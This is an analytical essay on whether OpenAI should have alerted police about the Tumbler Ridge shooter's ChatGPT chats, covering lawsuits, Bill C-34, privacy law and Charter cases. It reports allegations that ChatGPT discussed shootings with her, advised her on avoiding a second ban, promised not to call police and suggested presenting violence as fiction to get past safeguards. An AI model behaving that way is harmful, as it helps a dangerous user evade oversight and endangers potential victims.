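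This history could mean, as Hannaford implies, that another warning would have changed nothing. But the published accounts of the police visits concern illness, drugs and a fire, while OpenAI had conversations about shooting people. Neither the company nor the police had all of this information. The threat assessment specialists Mother Jones interviewed called this a common pattern in mass shootings: a relative, teacher or co-worker sees one warning sign, and nobody puts it together with the others. By that reasoning, a referral is most useful when police already have a file on the person.

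### What has emerged about the chats

When Hannaford wrote, the public knew little more than that the chats described scenarios of gun violence. On 24 September Mother Jones published what it presented as quotations from the chats. It reported that OpenAI had banned the first account after the shooter discussed attacking a well-known public place, and that on the second account the chatbot discussed shootings with her and advised her on avoiding another ban. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) pointed out that the magazine did not describe its sources. The magazine's November article, which described friendly exchanges about firearm equipment, relied on several unnamed people. Mother Jones also has a conflict of interest, which it disclosed in April, because its parent organization has sued OpenAI over copyright.

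Court records have since supported parts of this reporting. In early December, a California judge ordered the public release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had tried to keep them secret, Global News reported in *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. On 8 December, Johnson (2026) described the families' unredacted complaints in *‘Barbie with a body count’*.

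The families allege that in the spring of 2025 the shooter told ChatGPT that she thought about carrying out a mass-casualty attack, and sometimes about really doing it. They allege that in other exchanges she said she had access to firearms and was going to attack a particular public place. The chatbot allegedly assured her that it would not call the police. About six months before the attack, she asked how people online would see her after a mass shooting.

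These are allegations, and the plaintiffs chose which passages to quote. The quoted words are probably real, because OpenAI has the full conversations and could quickly expose an invented quotation, but the context may change their meaning.

No one has proven that she used ChatGPT to plan the attack in Tumbler Ridge. The possible targets in Johnson's account include places in Alberta, hundreds of kilometres away. Talk of attacking them would be strong evidence that she was dangerous, but it would not prove that ChatGPT helped her plan an attack on her former school.

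OpenAI has said little. It did not immediately answer The Canadian Press about either Mother Jones article, and the reporter, Mark Follman, was still waiting for answers in late September, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026). The company refused to give the chat history to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*) and went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). It seems to have been more forthcoming with the police, since an RCMP spokesman said in September that every company that had received a request from investigators had complied.

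Altman's apology in April was for not alerting the authorities, which is different from admitting that an alert would have saved anyone.

### From a flagged account to a prevented attack

Mother Jones quoted British Columbia's premier, David Eby, as saying in February that it looked from the outside as if OpenAI "had the opportunity to prevent this horrific loss of life". He added that he was trying not to rush to judgment. Survivors who sued in September also argue that OpenAI should have told police when it closed the account, according to The New York Times (2026). A referral could have prevented the attack only if OpenAI noticed the chats and passed them to police. Police would then have had to take them seriously, have the legal power to act, and do something that still had an effect in February 2026.

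OpenAI noticed and banned the shooter's first account but missed her second, so any warning would have had to come from the chats that led to the ban. OpenAI could probably have told police who she was, since it found the second account as soon as the RCMP released her name.

OpenAI decided not to refer the account to police, and there is good evidence that it could have decided otherwise. Some employees wanted to call the police. In her February letter, OpenAI's Ann O'Leary told the government that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it under its new rules. She wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that the company had made its criteria "more flexible" because a user may be dangerous without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. OpenAI had a motive to make its new policy sound effective, since ministers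 were threatening legislation. But the statement also helps the people suing the company, which makes it more credible.

Hannaford knew about this statement but does not mention it when he asks whether regulation would have made a difference. He notes that OpenAI had changed its policy, and his footnote cites a Globe and Mail article whose headline reports that the changes would have sent the shooter's messages to police.

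The unredacted complaints allege that a user named a target, mentioned access to guns and wrote that she was going to carry out the attack. If OpenAI's reviewers saw those messages, they lacked only the timing and might reasonably have called the police even under the old rules. The reports do not establish which messages the reviewers read.

It is much harder to know what the RCMP would have done with a referral. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now advocates for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that police have often responded badly to reports. An officer who received a printout of violent fiction about a stranger might well have filed it away without acting. But here the officer would have found a record of visits to the home, a detention under the Mental Health Act and a seizure of guns. That makes a serious response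 more likely, but the RCMP already knew these facts and had not prevented the attack.

The police would have had legal powers to act. Under the Criminal Code, they can get a warrant to seize weapons from someone who cannot safely have them, even if that person has committed no crime. A judge can then ban the person from having weapons for up to five years, and can restrict the guns of anyone who lives with that person. A law passed in 2023 also lets anyone ask a judge for an emergency ban of up to 30 days. British Columbia's Mental Health Act lets police take someone to a doctor if that person appears to have a mental disorder and is likely to endanger themselves or others. Police had already taken guns from this home, and the shooter had already been detained under the Mental Health Act.

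Those earlier interventions were also temporary, since the guns were returned and she came home from hospital. A 30-day ban in the summer of 2025 would have expired long before the attack, while a five-year ban would still have been in force. But even a five-year ban works only if police find the guns. The origin of the main weapon from the school was unknown, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether a search in 2025 would have found it, or whether she could have found another.

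A referral therefore had a real chance of helping, though nobody can say how large. British Columbia's claim that one phone call could have prevented the attack is plausible if "could" means that prevention was possible. Hannaford has good grounds to doubt that a call would have been enough, but much weaker grounds for suggesting that it would have made no difference.

### Different remedies, different answers

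Hannaford asks about state-controlled and heavily regulated AI in the same sentence, but the answers differ. A public Canadian model of the kind Sanders and Schneier want would almost certainly not have prevented the attack. The shooter used ChatGPT and regained access after OpenAI banned her. Staff at a public agency would have had no access to her conversations and no authority over the company's decision. They could have helped only if she had chosen their chatbot instead. Hannaford is right on this point, but it barely weakens Sanders and Schneier's case, which rests mainly on accountability and dependence on the United States.

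A reporting duty would have applied to OpenAI, but its effect would have depended on the referral threshold. If Parliament had copied OpenAI's old standard of a credible and imminent risk, the company could have made the same decision without breaking the law. A lower threshold could have required a referral in June 2025. No threshold would have helped with the second account, which OpenAI did not know about.

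Hannaford does not consider a third option, regulating how chatbots respond to people who talk about violence. The federal government's digital safety bill, C-34, would require AI companies to reduce the risk that chatbots communicate harmful content, and to have crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) quotes the law professor Robert Diab, who expects the bill to pass and says it would oblige companies to take steps against chatbots encouraging violence. Such rules could work without anyone sending conversations to the police, so most of Hannaford's objections about surveillance would not apply.

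There is some reason to think that making chatbots refuse to discuss attacks could help. Threat-assessment specialists told Mother Jones that chatbots can speed up violent thinking by giving troubled people information and approval. One cautioned that such cases don't prove the technology alone causes violence, because attackers usually have several motives and influences. The shooter had been in trouble for years before the chats that OpenAI flagged. A refusal might have discouraged her, or she might have moved on to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

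OpenAI changed its referral policy without waiting for a law, so a new reporting duty might add little if the company keeps its promise. But OpenAI can raise its threshold again at any time, and the promise does not bind any other company.

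## Rules on when AI companies must tell police about a user

Politicians who wanted more than OpenAI's voluntary promise asked for different things. Federal ministers mainly pressed OpenAI to change its own policy, while British Columbia's premier wanted a reporting duty for the whole industry. One minister also suggested that Canadian experts review flagged conversations. These proposals carry quite different risks, though Hannaford treats them all as a move toward surveillance.

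### What the ministers and the premier wanted

Evan Solomon, the AI minister, and Sean Fraser, the justice minister, met OpenAI representatives in Ottawa on 24 February, two weeks after the attack. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that Solomon said afterwards that officials had expressed "disappointment" that the company had not warned police, and that every option for regulating chatbots was open. Fraser told reporters that the government expected changes, and that if they did not come very quickly "the government's going to be making changes", according to The Logic.

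Hannaford writes that the government considered banning ChatGPT, forcing OpenAI to change its policy, or passing a law for all AI companies. He cites a Globe and Mail article for the ban, but its headline mentions only legislation. He acknowledges that OpenAI did change its policy, and the government did not ban ChatGPT.

On 4 March Solomon told Sam Altman that Canadian experts needed to assess conversations flagged for signs of imminent harm and judge whether to alert police. If OpenAI hired Canadian psychologists to advise its reviewers, the company would still decide, but if the experts worked for a public body, officials would be reading private conversations without a judge's authorization. Hannaford gives the request one sentence, although it comes closer than any other proposal he describes to the direct government surveillance he fears.

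British Columbia Premier David Eby wanted Parliament to set a minimum threshold for referring users to police, so that protecting children "comes before the interests of shareholders". After an online meeting with Altman on 5 March, he said OpenAI would help the province draft recommendations for federal reporting standards, according to The Canadian Press' *Calls to ban AI & social media for youth are growing* (2026). OpenAI knows best how its detection system performs, but it also had an interest in a standard it already met. In April, Attorney General Niki Sharma said the province would look to follow Manitoba and regulate chatbots and social media itself if Ottawa did not protect children, CFJC Today (2026) reported.

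Eby asked for much more in October, after US prosecutors charged James Bryant with conspiracy to murder. The FBI alleges that Bryant and the shooter spent months on Discord, a messaging platform, discussing tactics, locations and weapons for the attack. In The Canadian Press' *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint* (2026), Eby said that any AI or social media company that becomes aware of a conversation about causing harm should have to report it. He made the demand during a provincial election campaign, and compared the duty to calling 911, as anyone would, after overhearing such a conversation.

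But people in Canada who overhear a threat usually have no legal duty to call 911, and they do not keep a record of everything said near them. Eby's version would also cover private messages between two people, which Canadians may want to protect more than their questions to a chatbot. The FBI's allegations, if true, do support extending the duty beyond AI companies, because a duty limited to them would not have covered the place where the shooter did most of her planning.

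His condition that a company must "become aware" of the conversation is an important limit, because companies would not have to search for threats. But a company could avoid the duty by looking less carefully, and OpenAI found the shooter's first account only because it was looking.

Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes of McGill University proposed a different approach in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's policy brief *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, dated 24 February, the day of the Ottawa meeting. They wanted the government to revive its Online Harms Act, a social media bill that had died in the previous Parliament, and extend it to consumer chatbots. Companies would have to assess their products' risks, publish plans for reducing them, design the products suitably for children and answer to an independent regulator. The brief's summary cautions against a "reporting-first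 approach" because such an approach raises Charter and privacy concerns and neglects how companies design their products.

Hannaford does not discuss the brief. Owen and Hayes share his worry about sending conversations to police but favour regulation, a position his summary does not allow for.

### The lawsuits

A court could also create something like a reporting duty without new legislation. In March the family of Maya Gebala, the injured 12-year-old, sued OpenAI for negligence in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone in their position) and that the defendant breached that duty and so caused the injury.

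The duty of care is a serious obstacle for the family, because Canadian courts rarely hold one party responsible for failing to stop another from doing harm. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the hosts of a private party owed no duty of care to a stranger whom a drunken guest injured on the drive home. But the Court said a duty could exist where the defendant created or controlled the danger, supervised the wrongdoer, or ran a business that carries responsibilities to the public.

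In the claim, as Hannaford quotes it, the Gebala family alleges that the shooter treated ChatGPT as a counsellor or "pseudo therapist", and that OpenAI therefore had to report "clear and imminent risks of serious bodily harm or death" to people "identified with reasonable specificity". This duty is narrow and, like the policy under which OpenAI did not alert police, requires an imminent risk. OpenAI could answer that the shooter never identified Maya Gebala or her school in the chats it reviewed. The possible targets reported so far are elsewhere.

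The plaintiffs who sued in September make the stronger allegation that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended calling the RCMP. This would make it hard for the company to argue that it could not have foreseen violence. California law, too, does not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else, so plaintiffs need to show a special relationship or that the company itself added to the danger.

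British Columbia takes the second route in its own California suit over OpenAI's alleged role in helping the shooter plan the attack, according to The Canadian Press. Before suing, the province hired lawyers in both places and said the shooter had made explicit "flagged threats", Daily Hive's *B.C. wants to sue OpenAI in aftermath of Tumbler Ridge* reported. Sharma also used the case to argue for regulation, saying it showed an "urgent need for strong national safeguards", according to Omid (2026), in *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*.

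No court is known to have ruled on whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty to call the police. The December order in California dealt with publishing the chats. If the plaintiffs win, AI companies will have a strong financial reason to report more users, and they will have to guess the threshold for reporting from a judgment about one extreme case. Hannaford's recommendations are all addressed to Parliament, which could write a clearer rule.

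### What privacy law already allows

OpenAI could legally have called the RCMP in June 2025, provided it had reasonable grounds for concern. The federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) normally requires businesses to get a person's consent before disclosing their personal information, but it has two relevant exceptions.

The emergency exception lets a business disclose information to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens an individual's life, health or security. The business must then notify the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. Another exception lets a business disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a breach of the law, including an imminent one. This exception does not require the business to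 notify the person. British Columbia's privacy statute also has an emergency exception.

Both of PIPEDA's exceptions allow a business to disclose information but do not require it to. Canadian law did not oblige OpenAI to report the account, and failing to report a planned attack one knows about is not generally a crime in Canada.

The wording may still discourage companies from calling the police. "Emergency" suggests urgency, so a user who describes a shooting without giving a date may not seem to qualify. A company relying on this exception would also have to tell a possibly dangerous person that it had reported them to the police. Parliament could make reporting easier, without requiring it, by stating more clearly when a company may report and by protecting companies that report in good faith. This would avoid much of Hannaford's next objection, because companies would face no penalty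 for not reporting.

### Why Hannaford expects too many reports

Hannaford considers what would happen if the government told AI companies which kinds of messages police should review and punished companies that failed to hand them over. A company that missed a dangerous user would face a penalty and a scandal, while one that reported a harmless user would lose very little. Hannaford thinks a rational company would therefore report anything that raised "even the remotest suspicion".

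The police would then receive private conversations about things that are not crimes, from people they had no reason to investigate. They would normally need a warrant to obtain the same conversations themselves. Hannaford concludes that AI companies would be "deputized" into a state surveillance program that operates outside the warrant process.

He adds that neither AI systems nor regulators can reliably tell a person with harmful intent from one who is writing fiction, doing research or thinking through a disturbing subject. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards, according to The Canadian Press. If reviewers ignore anything that looks like a story, they can miss dangerous users, but otherwise they will report people who are only writing fiction.

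Hannaford gives no evidence that companies behave this way, but he could have cited Canadian banks, which face penalties if they don't report transactions that they have reasonable grounds to suspect are connected to money laundering or terrorist financing. Banks and other businesses file hundreds of thousands of these reports a year, far more than police could investigate.

#### An illustrative example

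Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and do not describe ChatGPT or any other real system.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in Canada, and 10 of them are planning serious violence. An automated detector catches 99 percent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others. It will flag about 10 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged user in a thousand is dangerous.

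If the company sent every flag to the police, officers would have to investigate 10,000 harmless people to find the 10 who posed a threat, and they would probably stop taking the reports seriously. Police would visit some of the harmless people over a short story or something they wrote on a bad night. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many users are dangerous, which nobody knows. If there were 1,000 instead of 10, the same detector would catch 990 of them, and about one flag in 11 would be correct.

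#### Human review and narrower thresholds

No politician has proposed sending automated flags straight to the police, and OpenAI's employees review them first. Suppose the reviewers in the example dismiss 99 percent of the harmless users and report nine of the 10 dangerous ones. The police would get about 109 reports, which a police force could manage, and one in 12 would concern a dangerous person.

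But if the company feared a large fine for every dangerous user it missed, its reviewers might dismiss only 90 percent of the harmless users. The police would then get about 1,000 reports on harmless people, or roughly 100 for every dangerous person. Human review also reduces privacy whether or not the company reports anyone to the police, because employees would still have to read 10,000 people's conversations.

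Parliament could reduce over-reporting by setting a narrow threshold, such as requiring a report only when a user states an intention to kill or seriously injure someone and also names a target or mentions access to a weapon. This would exclude most fiction and research, but it would also miss some real attackers who are vague or claim to be writing a story. Parliament could also punish companies only for lacking a proper review process or ignoring their reviewers' conclusion that a user met the threshold, rather than for every wrong judgment. Companies would then have little reason to report people they considered harmless.

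Another safeguard would be to have companies report to an agency instead of directly to the police. Banks send their reports to Fintrac, a federal agency that analyzes them and passes information to police only when it meets a legal test. A similar agency for chatbots could filter out weak reports, but the government would then hold thousands of people's private conversations, so Hannaford would have reason to object to that as well.

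#### Therapists and child abuse material

Supporters of a reporting duty can point out that the law already limits confidentiality in other fields. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose that a man planned to kill sex workers in Vancouver, even though their interview, arranged by the man's lawyer, was legally privileged. The court looked for a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. California goes further and can hold therapists liable for failing to act on a patient's serious threat against an identifiable victim.

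These rules show that a duty to disclose can coexist with private conversation, but they are a poor model for catching someone like the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Canada's rule mainly permits disclosure rather than requires it, and its conditions resemble OpenAI's old threshold. A therapist also knows the patient, has professional training and can ask questions before deciding, while an OpenAI reviewer works from a stranger's transcript.

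A federal law from 2011 comes closer to what Eby wants. It requires internet services to notify police if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone is using the service to commit a child pornography offence, but it does not require them to search for such material. A reporting duty for AI companies could use the same "reasonable grounds" threshold and also not require searches.

But child abuse images are much easier to identify than threats. The image itself is usually illegal and software can match it against known files, whereas a description of a shooting is usually legal and its meaning depends on the writer's intention. Companies make mistakes even with images, and they would make more with threats. In 2021 Google reported a San Francisco father over photographs of his toddler that he had taken for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

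### What Bill C-34 would require

The federal government introduced its own response, Bill C-34, on 10 June, five weeks after Hannaford's report. Culture minister Marc Miller sponsors the bill, whose short title is the Safe Social Media Act, according to Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026). The bill covers social media and AI chatbots but does not require companies to report anyone to the police.

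Chatbot companies would have a duty to protect children by adding design features that make their services safer, and a duty to act responsibly toward all users. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the second duty means reducing the risk that a chatbot will communicate harmful content or engage in harmful behaviour, and having emergency measures for crises. Harmful content includes material that incites violence.

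*Bill C-34* (2026), by the law firm Torys, describes the harmful behaviour in more detail. A chatbot must not pose as a human, or pose as a licensed professional and give advice that a user could reasonably rely on. It must not use manipulative techniques to create an emotional attachment that leads users to withdraw from other people or from reality. It also must not encourage self-harm, suicide or acts that could kill or seriously injure someone. Several of these rules would be directly relevant to a chatbot that acted as a "pseudo therapist", as the Gebala family alleges ChatGPT did.

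Sections 51 and 58 of Bill C-34 come closest to a reporting duty. Luke Neilson, the Justice Centre's vice-president, criticizes both in an opinion article for the Epoch Times, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions*. Section 51 would require a chatbot to immediately interrupt a conversation in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to cause death or serious injury, and refer the matter to suitable crisis services. Section 58(1) would require the company to disclose any criteria and process it has for telling police about a user who may kill or seriously injure someone. This disclosure would be part of the digital safety plan that every regulated company must publish.

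A company could therefore comply by publicly stating that it never refers anyone to the police. Before the attack, Canadians had little reason to know where OpenAI had set its threshold for contacting police, and no regulator was in a position to question it. Under C-34, journalists, politicians and users could compare companies' policies before a tragedy happens.

A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would assess these plans, audit companies and issue orders that it could enforce through the Federal Court. According to Torys, the maximum fine for an offence would be the greater of $20 million and 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous year. Neilson gives 3 percent, which may be the limit for penalties the Commission can impose without a prosecution.

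The bill leaves much of the detail to regulations. The Commission and the cabinet will decide how many users a service must have before the law applies, which design features will satisfy the duty to protect children, and how often companies must report. Section 53(e) also lets regulations add new kinds of harmful chatbot behaviour. The Commission must publish its draft regulations for comment and, on some subjects, consult the privacy commissioner or the RCMP. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness depends on how the details are worked out.

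### Would C-34 lead companies to over-report anyway?

In the Epoch Times, Neilson applies Hannaford's argument to the new bill. He writes that companies will have to monitor all conversations to find the ones section 51 describes, and that they may send "false positives" to the police out of caution because the duties are vague and the penalties large. He suggests that the "crisis intervention services" in section 51 could include the RCMP.

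He is right about monitoring, because a chatbot cannot interrupt a particular kind of conversation without checking for it. But the checking can be automatic, since the software already has to process every message to reply, and no employee needs to read the chat for the chatbot to interrupt it.

His reading of "crisis intervention services" is less convincing. California's law on companion chatbots has a similar provision, under which the chatbot refers the user to a suicide hotline or crisis text line and the company does not send the conversation to anyone. Also, if section 51 did require referrals to police, British Columbia would have had no reason to complain that the bill lacks a reporting duty.

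The penalties would give companies a reason to interrupt too many conversations, because section 51 requires interruptions. They would give companies much less reason to call the police too often, because the bill doesn't require them to call. The pressure to call could still come indirectly, since a company that had to publish its threshold for calling the police might lower it to avoid looking careless, and the Commission might encourage this when it assessed the plan. A clause stating that nothing in the bill requires a company to disclose conversations to police would answer part of Neilson's objection.

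### British Columbia's objections and the bill's progress

Sharma welcomed the bill the day after its introduction but said it fell short because it lacked a requirement for AI companies to report violent content to police, which the province had requested after the shooting (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). On this point the bill is closer to the McGill brief than to Eby's proposal.

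In September, after Mother Jones published its account of the chats, Sharma asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code as well. She wanted to ensure accountability for artificial intelligence, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Provinces cannot amend the Code because criminal law is a federal responsibility.

Such an amendment could work in at least two ways. Parliament could make it a crime for a company to ignore a serious threat, which would strengthen the incentive to over-report, since executives would fear a criminal conviction even more than a fine. Or it could make companies criminally liable when their chatbots encourage violence, which would not require anyone to report users. Counselling someone to commit a crime is already an offence, but prosecutors have to prove a guilty state of mind, which is difficult when software produced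 the words.

C-34 may already include part of what Sharma wants, if Robert Diab is right that it would require companies to act against chatbots that encourage violence. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised on 29 September that Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or something new, The Canadian Press reported. Public Safety Minister Gary Anandasangaree pointed to C-34 a week later when reporters asked him about the FBI's allegations. He said an independent body would decide whether it covered Discord.

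The House of Commons debated the bill in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. Most of the argument has been about a different part of the bill, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Geist (2026) objects in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the ban would begin before the Commission had any criteria for exempting safe services. A Conservative MP, citing the government's own estimates, told the House that the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start making rules. The chatbot provisions depend on the same Commission, so companies may not face detailed requirements until 2028.

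By 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Miller mentioned Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee, and said he was open to changes. MediaPolicy.ca expects amendments on the age ban and the definition of hate speech to dominate. The Liberals have a majority, so British Columbia will get a reporting duty in this bill only if the government changes its mind.

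## Whether government involvement would expose private conversations and silence users

A reporting duty would send some private conversations to the police. Hannaford thinks a state-owned chatbot would be worse, because the government would already hold all of them.

### Ownership and the power to read

He argues that a state that owned a chatbot would have "both the right and technical capacity" to monitor what people typed into it, even if it never did so. Users' privacy would depend on the government choosing not to look, which he calls "a fragile safeguard". He accepts that regulating private companies raises the same concern "to a lesser extent", because a company would still stand between the user and the state.

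He is right about the technical capacity. A hosted chatbot normally has to process a message in readable form before it can answer, so whoever runs the servers, including OpenAI, can store and read the conversation. The right to read it is harder to establish, because owning a server does not give anyone legal authority to search it for evidence. The Justice Centre's president, John Carpay, writes more carefully in the Epoch Times that government access without a judge would depend on "the specific implementation".

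Hannaford could have supported his suspicion by quoting Sean Fraser, the justice minister. Fraser said that knowing about the conversations "that law enforcement is currently blind to" would help prevent tragedies, according to 620 CKRM, a Saskatchewan radio station. He was describing private conversations as a gap in what police know, though he did not propose that officials read chats. Advocates outside the Justice Centre have also warned that online safety rules for chatbots could expose Canadians' intimate exchanges, The Logic (2026) reported in early March.

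### Employers' computers and library records

Hannaford compares a state chatbot to a work computer and a public library. He writes that employees know their employer may monitor everything they do on company equipment, and that library users know a state-owned institution often keeps a record of what they borrow.

Canadian law gives employees more privacy than he suggests. In *R. v. Cole* (2012), a technician found nude photographs of a student on a teacher's work laptop. The school board gave the laptop to the police, who searched it without a warrant. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the teacher had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his files even though the board owned the laptop, and that the board could not consent to a police search on his behalf. A majority of the Court applied *Cole* in *R. v. Reeves* (2018), one of the four cases Hannaford cites.

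A 2024 case from York Region, near Toronto, is even closer to that of a state chatbot. A school principal read and photographed two teachers' private log, which was open on a classroom laptop. The Court ruled that the Charter binds Ontario's public school boards, so the teachers had section 8 rights against their employer.

In both cases a public body owned the computer, and the people using it still had constitutional protection. But the teacher in *Cole* had a weaker expectation of privacy than he would have had at home, partly because of the board's policies. A government could try to weaken users' protection in the same way, by stating in a chatbot's terms of use that officials may read everything.

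The library comparison weakens Hannaford's argument. A library has to record who has a book until it is returned, but many Canadian libraries then delete the link between borrower and title, unless the borrower owes money or has asked for a reading history. Privacy statutes limit what public libraries may do with the records they keep, and librarians' professional codes treat reading as confidential. Four Connecticut librarians also went to court after the FBI demanded records of computer use from a group of libraries in 2005 and forbade the librarians to discuss it. The FBI abandoned the demand the next year.

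A public chatbot could follow the libraries and delete conversations by default. Users would lose their old chats, which many people like to go back to. But deletion would answer the complaint that privacy depends on the government's restraint, at least for past conversations, because a later government could not read what the operator had already deleted. Hannaford could reply that the later government might order the operator to stop deleting conversations.

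### The Supreme Court cases

Section 8 applies when the state intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Judges decide what is reasonable by asking what privacy people in a free society should have, rather than what risks a person took. They presume that a search without a warrant is unreasonable unless the government justifies it. A violation does not always free the accused, because a judge can admit the evidence if excluding it would harm the justice system's reputation more than admitting it would.

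Hannaford relies on four decisions to argue that Canadians keep this protection when someone else holds their information. The decisions largely support him, but none involved a chatbot, and he omits limits that matter for his argument.

#### Duarte

An informer in Ontario was helping an undercover officer, and the police paid the rent on the informer's apartment, according to JIBC (2017), a case digest from a British Columbia college that trains police. The police recorded Mario Duarte's conversations with the pair and charged him with drug offences. They had no warrant, but the Criminal Code allowed recording if one party to the conversation agreed, and both the informer and the officer knew about the recording. In *R. v. Sanelli, Duarte and Fasciano* (1990), usually called *Duarte*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the recording violated section 8 but admitted the evidence anyway.

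Hannaford cites *Duarte* for the principle that the state cannot use intermediaries to get information it could not lawfully obtain directly. That is a fair reading, since police arranged the recording in that case. But the Court also said that people must accept the risk that a listener will repeat their words to the police, though not the risk that the police are secretly making a permanent record.

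An OpenAI employee who decides to call the RCMP is in some ways like a listener who repeats a private conversation. But OpenAI can hand over a complete transcript rather than only what a person remembers, which is much closer to the recording in *Duarte*. Hannaford's argument would be stronger if he discussed this difference.

#### Spencer

In *R. v. Spencer*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2014, police found child pornography on a file-sharing network and traced it to an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Without a warrant, they asked the internet provider for the customer's name and address, and the provider complied. This led them to Matthew Spencer, who was using his sister's account.

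The Court held that the request was a search. A name and address reveal little on their own, but here they connected a particular person to what he had done anonymously online. The privacy statute that let the provider cooperate did not give police the power to search. The judges still admitted the evidence because the police had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully and the offences were serious.

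Hannaford accurately cites *Spencer* for the importance of anonymity. The case is also his best authority against informal cooperation between police and an AI company, because under it police cannot avoid section 8 by asking a company to cooperate voluntarily. However, the Court noted that different considerations may apply if a provider discovers a crime itself and reports it on its own initiative. OpenAI would have been closer to that situation if it had called the RCMP in June 2025.

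#### Marakah and Jones

Nour Marakah sent text messages about illegal gun sales to an accomplice. Police searched both men's phones unlawfully, and the trial judge excluded the messages from Marakah's phone but admitted the copies from the accomplice's. The Supreme Court of Canada overturned his convictions by five votes to two in *R. v. Marakah* (2017). The majority reasoned that the police were seeking the conversation itself, wherever a copy was stored, and that Marakah could expect privacy in it even though the accomplice was free to show it to anyone. The two dissenting judges thought he had lost all control over the messages once they reached the other phone.

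Hannaford cites *Marakah* to argue that people keep their privacy when their messages pass through "third-party systems". The case supports this only indirectly, because the third party was a person with a phone. The majority also said that text messages are protected only "in some cases".

*R. v. Jones*, which the Court decided the same day and Hannaford doesn't mention, is a better authority. Police had obtained Jones's text messages from a telephone company with a production order, a court order that makes a business hand over records. According to Law Times' *Text messages are private communications*, the Court agreed that Jones could reasonably expect privacy in the messages and could therefore challenge the order, but it dismissed his appeal. CIPPIC's *R v Marakah & R v Jones* (2017), a note by a University of Ottawa legal clinic that intervened in both cases, concludes that the state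 cannot avoid section 8 by getting messages from the recipient or the service provider.

Jones lost because the police had a valid court order. Section 8 can also allow police to obtain stored chatbot conversations, but they usually have to persuade a judge first.

#### Reeves

Thomas Reeves shared a home computer with his spouse, Nicole Gravelle. She reported finding what she believed was child pornography on it and signed a form letting an officer take it. The officer had no warrant and did not think he had enough grounds to get one. Police kept the computer for more than four months before searching it under a warrant that the courts later found invalid.

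All the judges excluded the evidence, and the majority in *Reeves* held that taking the computer had itself violated section 8. Gravelle was free to tell the police what she had seen, but she could not give up her spouse's rights for him. This supports Hannaford's argument, because a company that holds a user's conversations presumably cannot give up the user's rights either. But the majority expressly declined to decide what happens when a private citizen brings an item to the police without being asked.

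#### Bykovets, the case he omits

Hannaford cites no case later than 2018, so he omits *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), which would have supported his argument. Calgary police were investigating fraudulent online purchases from a liquor store and asked Moneris, the payment processor, for the IP addresses the buyers had used. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled five to four that this request was a search, even before police had connected either address to a name. The Court set aside Andrei Bykovets's convictions and ordered a new trial.

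Justice Andromache Karakatsanis wrote that an IP address is the key to a person's internet activity and ultimately to their identity. If police need legal authority to request an IP address, they almost certainly need it to ask OpenAI for the text of someone's conversations. The narrow vote is a reason for some caution, since the four dissenting judges saw no reasonable expectation of privacy in the addresses, but a chat that reveals a user's fears or medical problems is much more private than an IP address.

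### When a company's disclosure becomes a state search

Hannaford writes that "the result is the same" whether the state invades someone's privacy or a company hands over the data. The user may feel no difference, but the legal result depends on why the company disclosed the data.

Under *Spencer* and *Bykovets*, a police request for a user's information is a search. Section 8 of the Charter does not apply when OpenAI employees read a conversation to enforce the company's own rules, because the Charter binds only the state. But private employees can become agents of the state if they search because police encouraged or directed them to.

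The law is unsettled when a company finds something alarming and volunteers it to police. Diab (2023) explains in *Must the Police Refuse to Look?* that the Supreme Court has never directly decided whether police conduct a search or seizure when they receive and read private messages that a civilian brings them. Some lower courts have held that police did not intrude because someone else brought the evidence. Others have relied on the consent of the person who handed it over, and still others have required a warrant.

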